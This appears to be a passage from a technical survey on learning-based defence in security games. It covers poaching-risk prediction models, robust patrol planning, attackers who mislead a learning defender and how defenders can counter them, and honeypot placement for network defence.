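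Few patrol records contain signs of poaching. The share ranges from 14.3 per cent in one dataset to 0.25 per cent in another. At 0.25 per cent, ten thousand records contain only about 25 finds for a model to learn from. A model that never predicts poaching would be right 99.75 per cent of the time, so high accuracy does not show that a model is useful. Analysts instead check whether the model ranks cells where patrols found signs of poaching above the others.

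Step 3 handles missed snares more simply than CAPTURE does. Finding nothing in a five-kilometre search is better evidence that there are no snares than finding nothing on a 200-metre walk, so each model in the iWare-E ensemble uses a different minimum patrol effort and discards negative records that fall below it. All the models keep the positive records, because a find is reliable however short the patrol.

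The models in the ensemble can be Gaussian processes, which predict a cell's risk from the records of similar cells. They also give a variance, which is small where there are many similar records and large where there are few. Cells that rangers have never patrolled therefore tend to have uncertain predictions. In step 5, the planner scores a cell as

g × (1 − βν)

where g is the predicted chance of a find, ν is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how cautious the planner is. Suppose cell P has a predicted chance of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.8, and cell Q has 0.25 and 0.2. With β = 0, the planner prefers P. With β = 1, P scores 0.06 and Q scores 0.20, so it prefers Q.

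*Stay Ahead of Poachers* reports a gain of about 30 per cent from planning with uncertainty, but it measures that gain with the same cautious formula that the cautious plan is designed to maximize. The figure therefore doesn't show that rangers would find 30 per cent more snares. The deduction for uncertainty also steers rangers away from cells they know little about, so those cells stay unknown. LIZARD instead adds an allowance for uncertainty, which sends rangers to such cells.

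### Diffusion and flow matching

Two models from 2025 use generative methods, which produce many plausible maps of poaching instead of one number per cell. This could help a planner, because poachers who avoid one valley may all turn up in the next, and separate predictions for each cell don't show that.

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the method behind many image generators. In training, the program adds random noise to past maps of poaching until they are unrecognizable, and a neural network learns to remove the noise step by step, given the patrol effort. To make a prediction, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to turn it into a map. It does this 500 times and averages the results.

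On records from Murchison Falls, the diffusion model's mean squared error was 23.46, compared with 24.21 for a Gaussian process and 24.40 for linear regression. This is 3.9 per cent below linear regression, or about 2 per cent when measured by root mean squared error. The test used 31 samples, and the published margin of ±0.07 reflects variation between runs of the method, not how much the result might change with different samples. Some of the gain may also come from information about neighbouring cells, because the diffusion model used a network of 20 of them, whereas the baselines predicted each cell separately from two features. An improvement of this size would make little difference to a park. However, mean squared error tests only the average map, and the model's main attraction is the range of maps it can produce.

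The diffusion model treats recorded finds as the true level of poaching. *Generative AI Against Poaching* addresses missed snares with a model called WildFlow, which combines a generative method with a detection layer like CAPTURE's. If r is the probability that poachers were active in a cell that month and p_1, p_2 and so on are the chances of detecting them on each visit, the probability that every visit is clean is

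(1 − r) + r × (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × …

With r = 0.2 and two visits that each have a 40 per cent chance of a find, this gives 0.87. The program first fits this detection model and uses it to estimate how likely poaching was in each cell and month. It then trains a second model to predict those estimates from terrain, weather and the previous month's patrols, without using the rangers' finds as input.

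The second model, WildFlow, uses flow matching. Like diffusion, flow matching turns a random starting point into a plausible map, but it can start from any distribution. WildFlow starts from the prediction of a simple linear model plus some noise, and a neural network learns how to adjust each cell's risk, taking neighbouring cells into account. The network therefore has to learn only corrections to the linear model. This requires less data, which helps because the researchers train on only the three years before each test year.

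They score the models by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking of cells scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the fraction of records that are positive. The table shows averages over five test years at Murchison Falls and three at Queen Elizabeth.

| Model | Murchison Falls | Queen Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.367 | 0.186 |
| Graph neural network | 0.384 | 0.162 |
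| Diffusion | 0.347 | 0.155 |
| WildFlow | 0.411 | 0.205 |

All four models had a detection layer. WildFlow did best on average, though the graph neural network beat it clearly in one year at Murchison Falls, by 0.526 to 0.409. Diffusion did worse than logistic regression in both parks when the models had many features, which is another reason to give little weight to diffusion's small lead in the earlier test.

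The researchers also tested WildFlow with parts removed. At Murchison Falls, its average fell to 0.297 without the detection layer and to 0.372 without the linear starting point. Logistic regression scored only slightly below 0.372, so flow matching alone added little. For a park that has only a simple model, accounting for missed snares is probably a better first step than building a more elaborate network.

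None of these scores measures how well a model estimates the snares that nobody found. The test compares predicted finds with actual finds, and a model can predict finds correctly while overestimating poaching and underestimating detection by amounts that cancel out.

### Planning for the worst case near the prediction

A defender who trusts a prediction completely can do badly if the prediction is slightly wrong. Suppose a model gives an 80 per cent chance that poachers are in the north valley this week and a 20 per cent chance that they are in the south. The defender has one team, which can patrol one valley. If the team always goes north, it expects to be in the right place 80 per cent of the time.

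The planner in *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* instead looks for the patrols that do best against the worst distribution close to the learned one. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ τ(z) × log(τ(z) / p(z)), summed over all possible maps z

where p is the learned distribution and τ is the alternative. In the example, D is 0.10 if the true chance for the north is 60 per cent, and 0.38 if it is 40 per cent. A planner that allows for divergences up to 0.10 still sends the team north every time and can count on being right 60 per cent of the time. If it allows for 0.38, going north every time guarantees only 40 per cent, and the planner does better to toss a coin, which guarantees 50. With no allowance for error, the method simply follows the prediction, and with a large one it ends up close to maximin.

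A real park has far too many possible maps and patrols to compare them all, so the planner builds up a short list of each with a method called double oracle:

1. Start with the learned distribution and one random patrol plan.
2. Solve the zero-sum game between the plans and distributions on the lists, which gives a random mix of each.
3. Find the patrol plan that does best against the current mix of distributions.
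4. Find the nearby distribution that is worst for the current mix of plans.
5. Add both to the lists and return to step 2, until neither addition changes the result much.

The program solves step 4 by multiplying the probability of each map by exp(−γU), where U is the defender's payoff on that map, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the team always goes north, U is 1 when the poachers are there and 0 when they aren't. With γ = 1, the weight on the north falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and the weight on the south stays at 0.20, so the probability that the poachers are in the north becomes about 60 per cent. Larger values of γ allow for larger errors.

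In tests on artificial data and on records from Murchison Falls, this planner's average regret was 62 to 74 per cent lower than that of a planner that assumed the diffusion model was correct. But the payoff in these tests came from a formula for how snares and patrols affect the number of animals, not from animal counts. If that formula is right, the results show that the method copes with errors in the predicted snares.

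*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) also uses double oracle, but it minimizes maximum regret, the furthest a plan could fall short of the best one. It considers a range of values for each unknown parameter of the poachers' behaviour. Suppose plan X would save three animals in a bad year and four in a mild one, while plan Y would save two and nine. Maximizing the worst-case payoff favours X, which saves at least three animals. Minimizing maximum regret favours Y, which saves at most one animal fewer than X, whereas X can save five fewer than Y. Minimax regret is therefore better if some years are bad whatever rangers do, but maximizing the worst-case payoff is better if losing even one more animal in a bad year would be unacceptable.

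The 2021 method also plans over many periods. The diffusion planner accounts for last month's patrols when it predicts poaching, but holds the predicted snares fixed while it compares plans for the coming month.

### Unvisited cells and poachers who move

Testing a model on later patrol records doesn't show how well it predicts poaching where rangers seldom go, because those records mostly come from the same places as the earlier ones. The tests of the diffusion model were even narrower, since the researchers built each month's samples around the cells with the most recorded poaching that month. A planner can't know those cells in advance. To find out whether a model works elsewhere, rangers have to patrol some cells that it rates as low-risk or uncertain and compare the finds per kilometre with its predictions.

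A model trained on patrol records may also wrongly predict that patrols attract poachers or fail to deter them, because rangers go where they expect snares, and so heavy patrolling and heavy poaching often appear together. Varying patrol effort at random in some cells helps correct this, since effort there no longer depends on where rangers expect snares.

Rangers can make an accurate model inaccurate by acting on its predictions. If the park sends more patrols to the cells that the model rates as risky, poachers may move to neighboring cells, and a model fitted to several years of records will adjust as slowly as a bandit algorithm that averages all past visits.

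Models that include past patrols in a cell and its neighbours can adapt sooner, but only if the records cover enough changes in patrolling to show how poachers react. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) lists the interaction between PAWS's predictions and its game-theoretic model as future work. In the meantime, rangers can track finds per kilometre in a cell and its neighbours after they start patrolling that cell more. If finds per kilometre fall in the cell and rise in those next to it, the poachers have probably moved, and the old risk map no longer applies.

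## Attackers who mislead the defender or learn in their turn

A poacher may simply react to rangers by leaving a valley when they begin to patrol it. A more calculating poacher might choose his targets to influence where the rangers go next. He can try this against any method that learns from attacks, because he chooses the attacks that the defender observes.

### A lie in the game with one guard

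The attacker in this game gains 3 at A and 1 at B. A defender who knows this covers A with probability 3/4, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 3/4 and the defender −1/4. A defender who doesn't know the payoffs can look for the attacker's switch point by repeated halving, but Gan and colleagues point out that the attacker can act as if A were worth only 1 to him. He then goes to B as soon as coverage of A rises above 1/2, and the defender settles on (1/2, 1/2). After that, the attacker attacks A for an expected 3/2, twice what he would get by acting honestly, and the defender's expected loss doubles to 1/2.

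The table compares the two searches, assuming that the attacker chooses A whenever his real or pretended payoffs are tied.

| Round | Honest: coverage of A, target | Honest: attacker's payoff | Lying: coverage of A, target | Lying: attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.50, A | 1.50 | 0.50, A | 1.50 |
| Test 2 | 0.75, A | 0.75 | 0.75, B | 0.75 |
| Test 3 | 0.88, B | 0.88 | 0.63, B | 0.63 |
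| Test 4 | 0.81, B | 0.81 | 0.56, B | 0.56 |
| After ten tests | 0.75, A | 0.75 | 0.50, A | 1.50 |

Over the ten tests the liar earns 6.5, 2 less than an honest attacker would. Once the search ends, he makes up the difference within three rounds. Pretending no longer lowers his payoff, because an attacker who valued both targets at 1 might also choose A at (1/2, 1/2). His attacks look exactly like those of an attacker who really has the false payoffs.

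### Why the best lie leads to maximin

The coin toss is the defender's maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues prove more generally that, in any security game where a resource can protect any one target, the attacker has an optimal lie that makes the defender learn a maximin strategy.

The proof uses a limit on how much the attacker can gain by lying. Whatever the defender believes about the attacker's payoffs, the commitment it computes must give it at least its maximin payoff, because it could always choose its maximin strategy instead. The attacked target must therefore have enough coverage to give the defender that payoff. In the game with one guard, that coverage is at least 1/2, so no lie can earn the attacker more than 3/2 at A or 1/2 at B.

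The attacker reaches the limit by pretending that he gains exactly what the defender loses. The game then looks zero-sum, so the defender's best commitment appears to be its maximin strategy. If that strategy covers every target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, all the targets are equally good for the type he is imitating, and he can attack the one he truly prefers without revealing the lie. In such games every optimal lie has the same result. The defender's search leads to an allocation that it could have computed from its own payoffs at the start.

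Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, find the same floor on the leader's payoff in Stackelberg games generally. A follower can steer the leader to any outcome that gives her at least her maximin payoff by answering all but one of her possible commitments with the response that hurts her most. He can also efficiently compute the false payoffs that benefit him most. In one example, lying raises the follower's payoff from 0.01 to nearly 1 and cuts the leader's from 0.99 to almost zero.

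### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence after the search ends. Suppose the defender's list contains only the real attacker and a type who gains 1 at A and 3 at B. If the attacker imitates that type, the defender covers A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. To keep up the pretence he must attack B, for an expected payoff of only 1/4, so lying consistently doesn't benefit him. But he could drop the pretence once and attack A, for an expected payoff of 2.25. The defender's expected loss in that round would be 0.75, more than the 0.50 it would have risked under maximin. An attacker who plans a single large strike can therefore do more harm than the theorem suggests, although the defender will know afterwards that something was wrong.

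The theorem also ignores what the attacker loses by lying during the search, on the grounds that the defender will use the learned allocation for a long time. How much this loss matters depends on the attacker's patience, usually measured by the discount factor γ. A payoff one round from now is worth γ times as much to him as the same payoff today. In the halving search, the liar gives up 0.25 in each of tests 3 to 10 and gains 0.75 in every later round, so lying is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.84. An attacker who expects to leave within a few rounds would do better to take A during the search.

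The last assumption is that the defender would believe the false payoffs. If the rangers know from ivory prices that A is worth between 2 and 4 to any poacher, the lowest value the poacher can credibly fake is 2. The rangers then cover A with probability 2/3, so he gets 1 instead of 3/2 and they lose 1/3 instead of 1/2.

Gan and colleagues tested how much the range of believable types matters, using random games with 100 attacker types, up to 50 targets and one resource for every five targets. A defender who ignored the possibility of lying lost very little when all the types were random, but lost a lot when they also included the type whose payoffs make the game zero-sum. That type is hard to rule out because an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible has those payoffs.

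### Imitation when the defender has a list

When a defender works from a list of possible attacker types, the attacker can only pretend to be a type on that list. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies this case, and Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, examine how imitation changes the equilibrium of a security game. Birmpas and colleagues observe that finding the best lie is trivial with such a list, since the attacker can try every type and choose the best.

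An attacker gives up especially little by lying when the defender's method relies on a few test rounds. Suppose the defender's list contains the real attacker and a type who gains 1 at either target. The block method for target-only feedback tells the two apart by occasionally covering A with probability 5/8. The attacker sees the coverage before he acts, so he can recognize a test. If he returns every round, he can imitate the other type by attacking B in the tests, giving up 0.50 each time, and do as he likes in the other rounds, which the method ignores. With one test in every 20 rounds, he loses an average of 0.025 per round. In return, the defender covers A with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4 in the remaining rounds, which is worth 0.75 to the attacker each time.

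That method's guarantee doesn't cover this attacker, because it holds only if the order of attackers is fixed in advance. A defender who suspects that one attacker is behind most of the attacks shouldn't draw conclusions only from rounds that look different from the rest.

### Answering the lie with a policy

The attacker's lie works because the defender always uses the commitment that is best against the type it has learned. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit in advance to a policy, a rule that sets which allocation it will use for each type it might learn.

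In the game with one guard, suppose the list again contains the real attacker and the type who values both targets at 1. When the defender concludes that the attacker is the second type, she keeps A's coverage probability at 0.50 but lowers B's from 0.50 to 0.49. That type would now strictly prefer B, so a liar who keeps imitating it must attack B too. His expected payoff is then 0.51, compared with 0.75 if he had been honest. If the attacker really values the targets equally, the change lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.01.

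The defender must limit this change to the type that others want to imitate. Suppose it also lowered B's coverage from 0.25 to 0.24 when it learned the real attacker's payoffs. The attacker would then expect 0.76 from B and 0.75 from A, so he would attack B and the defender would lose 0.76.

Gan and colleagues compare policies by their efficiency. For each attacker type, they divide what the defender earns when attackers lie optimally by what it would have earned from honest ones, and the policy's efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. The worst payoff alone would not separate good policies from bad ones, because no policy beats maximin against a zero-sum attacker. If the defender's payoff in the example is the share of attacks it stops, ignoring the lie gives an efficiency of 0.50/0.75, or 0.67. The small change raises it to 0.49/0.50, or 0.98.

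For a finite list, their algorithm finds the most efficient policy. The defender chooses an efficiency to aim for, and then

1. computes the best commitment against each type and what it would earn if that type were honest;
2. puts the types in order, starting with the one against which it would earn the most;
3. takes each type in turn and finds the least coverage each target needs, both to secure the desired share of the honest payoff and to stop earlier types from gaining by imitating this one;
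4. finds the target that this type would attack under those minimum coverages, and assigns it as the outcome for this type, lowering any coverage that exceeds the original commitment;
5. checks whether the finished policy reaches the desired efficiency, adjusts the aim and repeats.

In the example, step 3 finds that A would need coverage of about 0.75 to deter the real attacker from posing as the second type, while B needs only 0.49. With those minimums, the second type would choose B, which gives the policy above. The algorithm is fast in security games, and every type does best by being honest. The same problem is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games.

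The policy deters only attackers who know about it. If a poacher lies without having heard of it, he attacks B, and the defender loses 0.51 per round, slightly more than if it had believed him. The defender therefore has to announce the policy or keep to it long enough for attackers to work it out. The defender also needs the list, because if any payoffs were believable, the attacker could claim to value A at 1.01 instead of 1 and get 1.49.

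For a defender without a list, Gan and colleagues suggest a heuristic based on quantal response. The defender keeps the commitment it learned but chooses at random which of the tied targets to make slightly more attractive. The chance of choosing a target rises with the defender's payoff from an attack there. An honest attacker doesn't mind which target is chosen, because the tied targets are all worth the same to him, but a lying attacker does, because their true values to him differ.

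In the example, both targets give the defender the same payoff at (1/2, 1/2), so the heuristic steers the liar to each target half the time. This lowers his average payoff from 3/2 to 1. He would get only 3/4 by being honest, so the heuristic reduces his gain from lying but does not eliminate it. In the experiments where the list included a zero-sum type, the heuristic usually did better than ignoring manipulation and worse than the optimal policy.

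### Reacting slowly

A defender can also make lying unprofitable by waiting before it acts on what it sees. Haghtalab and colleagues consider an attacker with discount factor γ, and scale his payoffs to run from 0 to 1. If today's attack can't affect the defender's allocation for D rounds, the most he can gain by misleading the defender is

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

The attacker won't give up more today than he can gain later by misleading the defender, so his choice is always within that amount of his best response. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the defender needs 0.9^D ≤ 0.001, which gives a delay D of 66 rounds.

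In the game with one guard, a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to 0.03 on the original scale, because the largest payoff is 3. The attacker gives up 3 − 4p by pretending to prefer B when A's coverage is p. He will do this only if p is above 0.7425, so he can lower the apparent switch point from 0.75 to 0.7425 at most. The defender then loses less than 0.01 per round, compared with 0.25 under the original lie.

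The delay grows quickly with the attacker's patience.

| Discount factor | Delay for a tolerance of 0.01 | If a round is a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 rounds | 8 months |
| 0.9 | 66 rounds | 5.5 years |
| 0.99 | 917 rounds | 76 years |

Shorter rounds don't help against an attacker who plans months ahead, because he will readily give up the gain from one short round for months of weaker defences. A discount factor of 0.9 per month means he looks about ten months ahead. For a network team that changes its allocation every hour, ten months is about 7,300 rounds, and the same tolerance requires a delay of about 11 years.

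### Batching and the regret bound

The simplest way to add a delay is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy acts only once every D rounds. This multiplies regret by up to D, because every copy has to learn the same things.

The defender loses less by batching, which means testing one allocation, then using the best allocation found so far until the delay is over, and only then acting on the test result. Haghtalab and colleagues apply this to Clinch, their search for the best commitment against a single attacker. Their version works in stages, each with half the target error of the one before. The defender's losses in the waiting rounds are large at first, but they soon become small because the allocation it uses in those rounds is already close to the best.

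For n targets, total regret is on the order of n × (log T + 1/(1 − γ)), ignoring some logarithmic factors. The term for the attacker's patience, 1/(1 − γ), is added to log T rather than multiplied by it. For a park with 25 targets, 500 rounds and γ = 0.9, the formula gives a regret of about 400 out of a possible 500, even without the constants and omitted factors, so it gives rangers almost no guarantee.

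The proof also needs a far smaller tolerance than 0.01. Suppose there are 25 targets with linear payoffs, and the attacker would still choose each target that can draw an attack under some allocation that covers it with probability 0.1. The first stage then requires answers accurate to 0.00001, so the defender must wait about 140 rounds after each test. A hundred tests would take 14,000 rounds, or 19 months for a team that changes its allocation every hour.

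A defender who doesn't know γ can run several copies of the search with delays of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on. Each copy keeps a range of coverage probabilities that should contain the best allocation. The defender starts with the slowest copies, which are the hardest to mislead, and uses the faster ones to narrow the range only while all the ranges overlap.

### What delay costs when attackers change

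A slow defender is also slow to notice a new attacker. Suppose it covers A with probability 0.74 when an attacker arrives who gains 1 at A and 3 at B. He attacks B, and the defender loses 0.74 per round instead of the 0.26 it could limit him to. Over a delay of 66 rounds, this means about 32 more successful attacks. The delay reduces the defender's loss by about 0.24 per round by preventing the old attacker's lie, so the defender needs more than 130 rounds against that attacker to make up for one such change.

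One common reason for discounting is that the attacker may leave. If that is why γ = 0.9, he has a one in ten chance of leaving each round and stays for ten rounds on average, so about six or seven attackers would come and go during a delay of 66 rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues avoid this problem in security games by assuming that the payoffs never change. That assumption suits a gang that replaces its members but keeps its aims. In a park where farmers protecting their maize may replace an ivory hunter, the payoffs can change, and the defender may do better to react quickly and accept some risk of deception.

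Delay limits what an attacker will sacrifice in one round. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) instead limits the total across all rounds. A leader estimates a follower's type from noisy observations of the follower's actions, which the follower can distort as long as the sum of the squared distortions stays within a fixed budget. The leader's regret grows with the larger of log T and the budget, where T is the number of rounds. Over 500 rounds, log T is about 6, so a budget of 5 makes little difference, while a budget of 60 raises regret roughly tenfold. These figures don't carry over to patrols because the follower in this game picks a number rather than a target.

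They also find that a small amount of manipulation can help the leader if her learning rule is biased and the follower happens to move her estimate in the right direction. The same could happen to a defender who overestimates A's value. If the defender covers A with probability 0.80, the attacker goes to B and the defender loses 0.80. If the attacker tricks the defender into lowering the coverage to 0.70, he gets 0.90 at A instead of 0.80 at B, and the defender's loss falls to 0.30.

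### Attackers who run learning algorithms

An attacker who can't observe the coverage probabilities may learn from his own results, as a poacher does when he returns to places where his snares survived. His choices then depend on the defender's past allocations as well as the current one, even though he isn't trying to mislead anyone.

If the defender keeps one allocation, any attacker with a no-regret algorithm will eventually best-respond to it. Hartline (2026) concludes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a leader can always get the Stackelberg payoff from such a follower by keeping its strategy fixed, but this may take a long time. With A covered at 0.74, the real attacker gains only 0.04 more per round from A than from B. Hartline's bound for multiplicative weights guarantees that the attacker's average regret is below 0.04 only after about 15,600 rounds. With coverage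 of 0.70, the difference is 0.20, and the bound falls below that after about 620 rounds. Many attackers learn faster than the bound guarantees, but when the attacker has to learn by experience, the defender should still stay further from the coverage at which A and B are equally attractive to the attacker.

In this game, no sequence of guard placements does better against a "mean-based" attacker than committing to (3/4, 1/4). Mean-based learners, which include multiplicative weights and the perturbed-leader methods, rarely choose an option whose average payoff so far is clearly worse than the best. Suppose the guard stays at B for 100 rounds and then at A for 300, and the attacker can see what he would have earned at each target. After the first period, his total for A is 300. B's total takes the whole second period to catch up, so he keeps attacking A, where the guard now is. The defender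 stops 300 of the 400 attacks, the same three-quarters it could get by commitment.

The trick does work in other games. Hartline describes one in which the follower has three options and the leader's best commitment earns 0. For the first half of the rounds, the leader plays an action that gives the follower's first option a small lead and the second large losses. The leader then switches to an action that makes the second option the follower's best response. The first option soon loses its lead, but the second option's early losses still count against it, so the follower moves to the third, which benefits the leader. The leader averages about 1 per round.

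Algorithms with no swap regret resist this. For each option the learner chose, swap regret measures how much better some other option would have done in the same rounds. After a few rounds with the third option, the follower in Hartline's game would notice that the second was doing better, whatever had happened earlier. Hartline shows that if there is only one possible type, no leader can keep getting more than the Stackelberg payoff from such a learner. With several types, the learner needs a stronger guarantee.

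The defender can also be exploited. The patrol algorithm FPL-UE follows the perturbed leader, so an attacker who knows how it works could spend weeks building a misleading record of attacks. A known conversion, which Hartline explains, turns any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

### Using predictions against an attacker who learns

Finding the best commitment by testing allocations is much harder when the attacker learns slowly. A mean-based attacker responds to his whole history, not just the current coverage, so each test must last long enough to outweigh everything before it. If each test must last as long as all the earlier ones combined, twenty tests take more than 500,000 times as long as the first.

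Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, ask whether a machine-learning prediction can shorten this search. The prediction may be a table of the attacker's payoffs or a simulator of how he learns. If the simulator is accurate, the defender can restart it before each test and never has to outweigh the history left by earlier tests. The number of rounds needed then grows polynomially with the size of the game, when it could otherwise grow exponentially.

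Advice may also be wrong, and checking it is easy only in small games. If the advice for the game with one guard is to cover A with probability 0.75, the defender can try 0.73 and 0.77, holding each until the attacker settles on a target. If the attacker prefers A at 0.73 and B at 0.77, the switch point lies between them and the advice is nearly right. With many targets and allocations, checking a recommended commitment can take as many rounds as finding it without advice.

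Handina and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee, in every game, both a payoff close to the Stackelberg payoff when the advice is accurate and no regret when it is wrong. Their proof uses an attacker who responds to the recommended commitment as if he had different payoffs, for long enough to make the advice look false. The defender can't tell whether the advice is bad or the attacker is pretending, so it risks either abandoning good advice or following bad advice while its regret keeps growing.

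They therefore set a lower goal, which requires that the attacker have low regret over every sufficiently long window of rounds. The defender

1. runs an ordinary no-regret algorithm for one window and adds up its payoff;
2. follows the advice for one window and does the same;
3. commits to the advice if it earned more by a set margin;
4. otherwise runs the no-regret algorithm for another window, since the attacker may have changed his behaviour in the meantime, and commits to whichever option wins the same comparison.

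This guarantees the defender at least the payoff from one of the outcomes that two no-regret learners could reach together. There may be several such outcomes, and this one may not be the best for the defender.

The researchers tried the method in a simulated game between rangers and a poacher on a grid of nine cells. Their map, based on tracking data for African elephants from April to September 2011, has six elephants in one cell, one in each of two others and none elsewhere. The poacher gains the number of elephants in his cell if he avoids the rangers, and loses 2 if they catch him. The rangers gain the number of elephants in his cell if they catch him, and lose the same number if they don't.

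The correct advice was to cover the rich cell with probability 13/19 and each of the two poorer cells with probability 3/19. The wrong advice was to always guard the rich cell, which sends the poacher to a poorer cell, where the rangers lose 1 per round. The method followed the correct advice and earned more than the no-regret algorithm alone, but when given the wrong advice, it went back to that algorithm.

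The experiment is small, and its payoffs favour the good advice. At 13/19 the poacher expects about 0.53 from each of the three cells with elephants. The rangers expect to gain 2.2 if he picks the rich cell and to lose 0.7 if he picks a poorer one, so their result depends on how he breaks the tie. The scoring also rewards catching poachers over deterring them, as it does in FPL-UE, MINION and LIZARD.

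### Whether real attackers would do this

To mislead the defender successfully, an attacker needs to know roughly how the defender learns and stay long enough to benefit. With monthly rounds, the lie in the halving search would reduce a poacher's takings by about 30 per cent for eight months before it brought him any gain. Someone who snares to feed a family is unlikely to wait that long. In 2025, Personnat and colleagues still assumed myopic attackers, and considered this reasonable because attackers in security games want an immediate gain.

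Poachers who share the same ground have even less reason to mislead the rangers. One who sets his snares in a poor valley to deceive them is the only one who gives up catch, while the others also benefit from lighter patrols in the rich valley. If he is one of thirty, his snares will hardly change the record. A gang that controls an area doesn't have this problem, and neither does a network intruder who plans to stay for months and can read the defenders' monitoring settings, so deception is a more serious concern with attackers like these.

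The defender can't detect a perfect imitation from the attacks alone, but Hartline describes a method that shows which explanations fit the attack records. Researchers developed it to estimate what advertisers in online auctions are willing to pay. For each possible set of payoffs, the analyst calculates how much regret the observed choices would imply. For the liar's ten tests, the regret is zero if A is worth 1 to him and about 0.70 per round if A is worth 3. Either he values A at 1 and chooses well, or he values it at 3 and has a reason to choose badly. To tell which, the defender needs outside evidence, such as market prices, confessions or what an intruder does with the data he copies.

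An attacker who lies carelessly about his payoffs gives himself away through inconsistent choices. If his payoffs are fixed and linear in coverage, the allocations at which he prefers a given target form a convex region. An attacker who chooses A at coverage of 0.5, B at 0.6 and A again at 0.7 is therefore not responding to any such payoffs. He may be lying or making mistakes, or there may be more than one attacker. Birmpas and colleagues show that a careful liar can get what he wants while keeping his choices consistent with fixed, linear payoffs.

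Timing is harder to fake. If a search with short delays and one with long delays produce different allocations, the attacker may be misleading the defender in the search with short delays. The end of the game is also informative, because a lie in the last round can bring no later reward. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) study deception over a limited number of rounds in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*. Poachers who must leave before the rains, for example, have little reason to pretend in their final weeks. If attacks on a valley jump then while coverage and animal numbers stay the same, the rangers should doubt the preferences they learned earlier in the season.

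## Learning to defend a computer network against intruders

Unlike a poacher, whose attack is over once he has set his snare, a network intruder usually starts on a machine of little value and moves from one machine to another until he reaches something worth stealing or damaging. This gives the defender several chances to stop him, but the right action depends on how far he has got.

The defender can't observe an intruder directly, so it relies on alerts from an intrusion detection system, software that flags suspicious activity. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for automated defence, describes these alerts as mostly noise and notes that isolating or restoring a machine is disruptive whether or not an intruder was there. Many organizations already automate such responses with fixed rules. The audit identifies no defender in production whose response policy came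 from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), so the evidence on such defenders comes from simulations and test networks.

Researchers often model network defense as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The state is the network's true condition, such as which machines the intruder controls. The defender keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every action and alert. The defender's policy specifies an action for each belief.

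### Learning who is there from alerts

Suppose an intruder belongs to one of two types, equally likely at first. On any day, type 1 triggers a certain decoy with probability 0.6 and type 2 with probability 0.2. After one alert, the probability of type 1 is

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

A second, independent alert raises the probability of type 1 to 0.9. If the first day had passed without an alert, the probability would have fallen to 0.33.

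The defender should count alerts separately only if they are independent. If one automated scan touches the decoy ten times, the defender has learned no more than from a single touch, and its belief should stay at 0.75. Counting all ten alerts separately would put the odds of type 1 at 59,049 to 1.

Suppose the decoy also gives a false alarm on 30 per cent of days. Type 1 then produces an alert on 72 per cent of days and type 2 on 44 per cent. One alert raises the probability of type 1 only to 0.62, and two raise it to 0.73. The probability passes 0.9 only after alerts on five days in a row.

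False alarms do more damage when the defender isn't sure there is an intruder. The table shows the defender's beliefs after one alert, if the chance of an intruder was 10 per cent beforehand and the two types were equally likely.

| Days with a false alarm | Probability of an intruder | Probability of type 1, if there is an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.70 |
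| 30% | 0.18 | 0.62 |

If restoring a machine causes a loss of 1 in service and leaving an intruder on it causes a loss of 5, the defender should restore the machine when the probability of an intruder is above 0.2. One alert justifies restoring it if the false alarm rate is 10 per cent, but not if the rate is 30 per cent.

### Placing honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy machine with no legitimate users, so almost any contact with it is suspicious and false alarms are rare. But the defender can run only a few honeypots and has to decide where to put them.

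Park and Dagher (2025), in *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, model a network as a map of machines and the connections between them. Attackers differ in skill, which determines the connections they can use, and in which machine they want to reach. In each round, the defender

1. observes which connections the attackers used and whether they touched a honeypot;
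2. updates the probability of each attacker type by Bayes' rule, as in the example above;
3. computes the best randomized placement against the updated mix of types, assuming that each attacker best-responds;
4. moves the honeypots and starts the next round.

A machine's value depends on its distance from the targets. In the case study, each step away multiplies the value by 0.4, so a machine two steps from a target worth 20 is worth 3.2. If an attacker passes through a machine worth V, the defender loses V without a honeypot there and gains V − 3 with one, where 3 is the honeypot's cost. When the attacker is certain to pass through the machine, a honeypot therefore improves the defender's result by 2V − 3. This is 3.4 at two steps but −0.4 at three, so the defender shouldn't place honeypots too far from the targets.

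The case study has a network of 15 machines and pairs of attackers in seven combinations of skill and target. Some highly skilled attackers reached their targets in the first two rounds, but none succeeded after that. In larger simulations, the method usually did better than placing honeypots at random or on the most valuable machines. With only one honeypot, it sometimes did worse because the defender started without knowing which type of attacker it faced.

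Park and Dagher don't model partial observation, and their update could fail badly with real alerts. If an attacker uses a connection that a low-skilled type can't use, that type's probability falls to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. One faulty log entry could therefore rule out the attacker's true type. A defender can avoid this by assuming that every type has a small chance of producing any alert.

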